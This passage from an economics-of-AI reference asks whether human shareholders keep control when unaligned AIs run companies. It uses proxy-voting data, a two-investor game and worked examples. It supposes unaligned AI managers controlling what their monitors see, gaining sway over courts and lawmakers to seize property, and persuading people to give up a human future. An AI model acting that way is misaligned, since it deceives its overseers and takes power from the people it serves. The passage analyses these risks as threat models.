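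Shares with unequal votes are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. But an investor who insisted on equal votes would have missed those returns, and anyone who holds the whole market owns many shares that carry little control.

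Formal voting power doesn't always decide the outcome either. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The company needed its employees' work and its investors' money. In an automated company, AIs would do the work, so they would be the ones who could threaten to stop. Passive owners could still refuse to provide new money, but this would matter to a growing company only if it couldn't fund its growth from profits.

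### How index funds vote

Most small investors own shares through a fund, and the fund usually casts the votes. The three largest index managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, own roughly 20% of the US stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. Vanguard backed 8.6% of dissident shareholders' board candidates, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%.

*US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found that in 2025 the three firms supported 98.7% of managers' proposals and 7.5% of shareholders' proposals. Forty smaller US fund managers supported 28.8% of shareholders' proposals, and eight European ones supported 46.7%. Shareholders' proposals seldom pass. The *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) counted 622 of them in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies,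 and 30 won a majority.

Most votes are routine, so index funds' high support for managers doesn't prove that the funds are careless. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks at votes on which a company's managers disagreed with ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote. Index funds sided with the managers 10.1 percentage points more often than active funds. When the managers and ISS agreed, the two kinds of fund voted alike.

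Index funds say they influence managers in private instead. To test this, Heath and colleagues studied companies in which index funds suddenly held more shares because of a change in the Russell stock indexes. The managers' proposals became no less contentious, and their pay became less closely tied to the share price. Private influence is hard to observe, but these results suggest it achieves little.

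The funds have few people to do this work and little reason to hire more. Heath and colleagues cite a count in which the three largest index managers had an average of 21 staff to oversee 17,849 companies, or about one person for every 850. Suppose a fund that owned 5% of a company could spend £1 million to bring about a change that raised the company's value by £10 million. The fund's investors would gain £500,000, which is less than the effort cost them, although shareholders as a whole would be £9 million better off. Rival funds tracking the same index would share the benefit without paying anything.

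### Managers who know more than their owners

Even an owner with plenty of votes has to know how to use them. Millidge argues that managers have far more control than investors because they spend every day on one company, while a diversified investor divides her attention among thousands. She can usually stop the worst abuses but do little else.

He expects AI to widen this gap. AI managers would know more than their investors, act faster and coordinate better, often in new industries that people barely understood. People might therefore lose their last realistic chance to regain control while they still legally owned most of the economy.

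One reply is that owners can use AI too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, had dropped its outside voting advisers and would rely on an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the system analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and makes recommendations to fund managers.

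Cheaper analysis would make it worthwhile for more owners to intervene. If AI cut the cost of the £1 million intervention to £100,000, the fund with a 5% stake would gain £400,000 for its investors. An AI monitor also doesn't need to be as good as the manager at running the company, since checking a decision is often easier than making it.

But a monitor can examine only the information it gets, and an unaligned manager might control what that is. If the alignment tax were large, the monitor, like an aligned auditor, might also not be capable enough to check the manager. And no amount of analysis would help a Class A shareholder outvote the founders.

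### When every owner funds the rival

An owner's choice of operator also affects other people, because every pound she moves to an unaligned operator gives unaligned AIs more of the economy to run. The following example is this reference's own analysis and uses invented figures.

Anna and Ben have £100 each and together own 99% of the world's wealth. An unaligned AI owns the rest. Aligned operators pay investors 9% a year. Unaligned operators earn 10% and pay investors 9.8% after taking a fee. As unaligned AIs run more of the economy, they gain influence with courts and lawmakers, and it becomes easier for them to take other people's property. Each investor who moves to an unaligned operator therefore raises the loss rate λ by 0.6 percentage points for both investors.

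| Yearly gain | Ben uses an aligned operator | Ben uses an unaligned operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna uses an aligned operator** | Anna £9.00, Ben £9.00 | Anna £8.40, Ben £9.20 |
| **Anna uses an unaligned operator** | Anna £9.20, Ben £8.40 | Anna £8.60, Ben £8.60 |

Anna earns 20p more with an unaligned operator, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both move, and each ends up 40p a year worse off than if both had stayed.

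The effect on their share of the world's wealth is much larger. If the unaligned AIs reinvest their fees and everything they take, Anna and Ben's share falls from 99% to 50% in about 49 years, compared with 460 years if both had stayed with aligned operators. Unaligned AIs also run the whole economy from the day both investors move, long before they own half of it.

The problem gets worse with more investors. If a million people shared Anna and Ben's wealth equally, each person's choice would barely affect the loss rate, so each would gain nearly the full 0.8 points by moving. With these figures, an investor would stay with aligned operators for purely financial reasons only if she owned more than two thirds of all the capital that people hold. The three big index managers hold about a fifth of the US stock market, so they would fall far short of that even if they acted together.

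The table also leaves out what happens to the aligned operators. If they lost their customers, they would have less money for research and would probably fall further behind, which would let unaligned operators charge higher fees. If the alignment tax rose from 10% to 30%, the maximum fee would rise from one percentage point of return to three.

Owners could solve this problem by acting together. A tax of slightly more than 20p on every £100 invested with an unaligned operator would stop Anna and Ben from moving their money to one. With a million investors, the tax would have to be slightly more than 80p. The government could spend the revenue on improving aligned AI. But it would need to adopt the tax before unaligned AIs had much influence over lawmakers, and other countries would have to adopt it too, or investors would move their capital abroad.

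### What money buys

The best argument for the sixth premise is that spending directs production. A company run by an unaligned AI still has to make something that somebody will buy. If people do most of the world's spending and want hospitals, hospitals will be profitable, and AIs that don't care about patients will build them.

An owner who saves nearly everything isn't using this influence yet, though. Suppose aligned owners receive £9.90 a year, spend £1 and reinvest £8.90. They decide how to use the £1, while the operators decide how to use the £8.90 and all the existing machines. Saving maintains the owners' share of wealth, but until they spend it, they mostly have a claim on future influence.

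How much that claim will buy depends on prices. If land makes up 10% of all wealth, someone with 1% of all wealth could buy a tenth of the world's land. Suppose AIs then want land for solar panels and bid up its price until it makes up half of all wealth. The same 1% would now buy only 2% of the land. Energy could become more expensive in the same way.

This loss is limited because land can never be worth more than total wealth. As long as every plot is for sale at the market price, 1% of wealth will buy at least 1% of the land. A holder of the market portfolio is safer, since she already owns some land and gains when its price rises. But if she wants to use her land as a park, she has to give up the rent an AI would have paid for it.

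The limit doesn't apply to resources that nobody will sell, such as asteroids that a self-owning AI has claimed. They would have no market price, so an estimate of the world's wealth might leave them out. If people owned 90% of everything on the market, but half of all resources were outside the market and belonged to AIs, people would own only 45% of all resources.

Influence also isn't always proportional to wealth. In a war that the richer side is sure to win, the side with 60% of the world's resources may have all the influence. People who began with 99% would have more than a proportional share of influence in such a war until their share of resources fell below half.

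### Handicaps that come from values

Aligned owners could fall behind even if the alignment tax were zero, because their intentions can be a handicap. An owner whose AI is perfectly aligned and works as well as any other may still lose to a rival whose goals are easier to achieve by competing ruthlessly.

An owner who refuses to let her AI lie, cheat or steal is at a disadvantage against rivals who allow it. Protecting human bodies is another handicap, because they are fragile and need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival may save money by not checking whether the AIs it builds will share its values. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whatever their merits.

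Passive ownership can make up for any handicap that lowers the return on capital. If a company earns more because it lies to its customers or skips expensive checks on its AIs, its shareholders earn more too. An owner willing to hold those shares loses no money by having higher standards in her own business.

Ownership can't make up for costs that fall on the owners themselves, such as the cost of feeding and protecting them, which comes out of their wealth whoever runs their investments. Ownership also doesn't protect people from persuasion. If AIs talk them out of wanting a human future, they may keep all their shares and vote for a different one.

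The hardest rival to bargain with would be an AI that wanted only to expand. Most agents want resources for some further purpose. An AI that wants to build telescopes would not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, because it would have nothing left to build with. People and such an AI could agree not to waste resources on a race. An AI that valued only expansion would have no reason to agree, because it wants to race.

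An AI that burned resources to travel faster than people's probes could gain a decisive advantage. On a journey that takes the probes a billion years, an AI travelling 1% faster would arrive about ten million years earlier. It would get the whole galaxy if whoever arrives first keeps it. Whether burning resources would increase speed depends on the physics of space travel, and nobody knows how likely such an AI is to exist.

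Buying shares in an AI that puts everything into further expansion wouldn't help. It would never pay a dividend, and a share that will never pay anything is worthless once nobody expects to resell it. Investors could refuse to fund such an AI while it was small and needed their money, but someone who automatically buys every new share would be helping it grow.

Stopping it would probably take rules about which AIs anyone may build, and perhaps limits on weapons and space settlement. These rules would need a very powerful enforcer, which might become a tyranny or prevent so much change that civilisation stopped learning. People would have to weigh those dangers against the danger from the AI, and a larger investment portfolio would do little to reduce either.

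### Refusing to profit from harm

Some aligned owners won't want a stake in every rival. Suppose the market returns 10% a year, but a fifth of it consists of companies that earn 14% by poisoning rivers or cheating old people out of their savings. The other companies earn 9%. An owner who avoids the harmful companies earns one percentage point less than the market, the same amount she would lose to a 10% alignment tax.

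Refusing to own harmful companies can cost more when more owners do it. With fewer buyers, a harmful company that pays out £10 a year might fall in price from £100 to £50, and anyone who still bought it would earn 20% a year. If the buyers were unaligned AIs, they would grow richer because other owners had refused.

The low price might also prevent some of the harm. If £100 of new equipment adds only £50 to the company's value, the company can't pay for the equipment by selling new shares. A boycott by most of the world's owners could therefore stop such companies from growing, unless their profits could pay for new equipment. As with Anna and Ben, each owner would bear the full cost of refusing, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

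An owner could instead keep her shares and try to change the companies. Stewart found that US sustainable funds, which take account of social and environmental concerns, backed 36.9% of shareholder resolutions in 2025, about five times the rate of the three big index managers. An index fund that voted this way could hold the same companies as other index funds and earn nearly the same return. But its votes would achieve little at companies where founders held most of the control.

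She could also spend the profits on repairing the damage. If she has £100 in the whole market, the harmful fifth earns her £2.80 a year, compared with the £1.80 it would earn in the other companies. If repairing her part of the damage costs 50p, she could pay for it out of the extra £1 and keep the other 50p. If the repair costs £5, or the victims are dead, the extra £1 can't put things right, and she can avoid profiting from the harm only by accepting the lower return.
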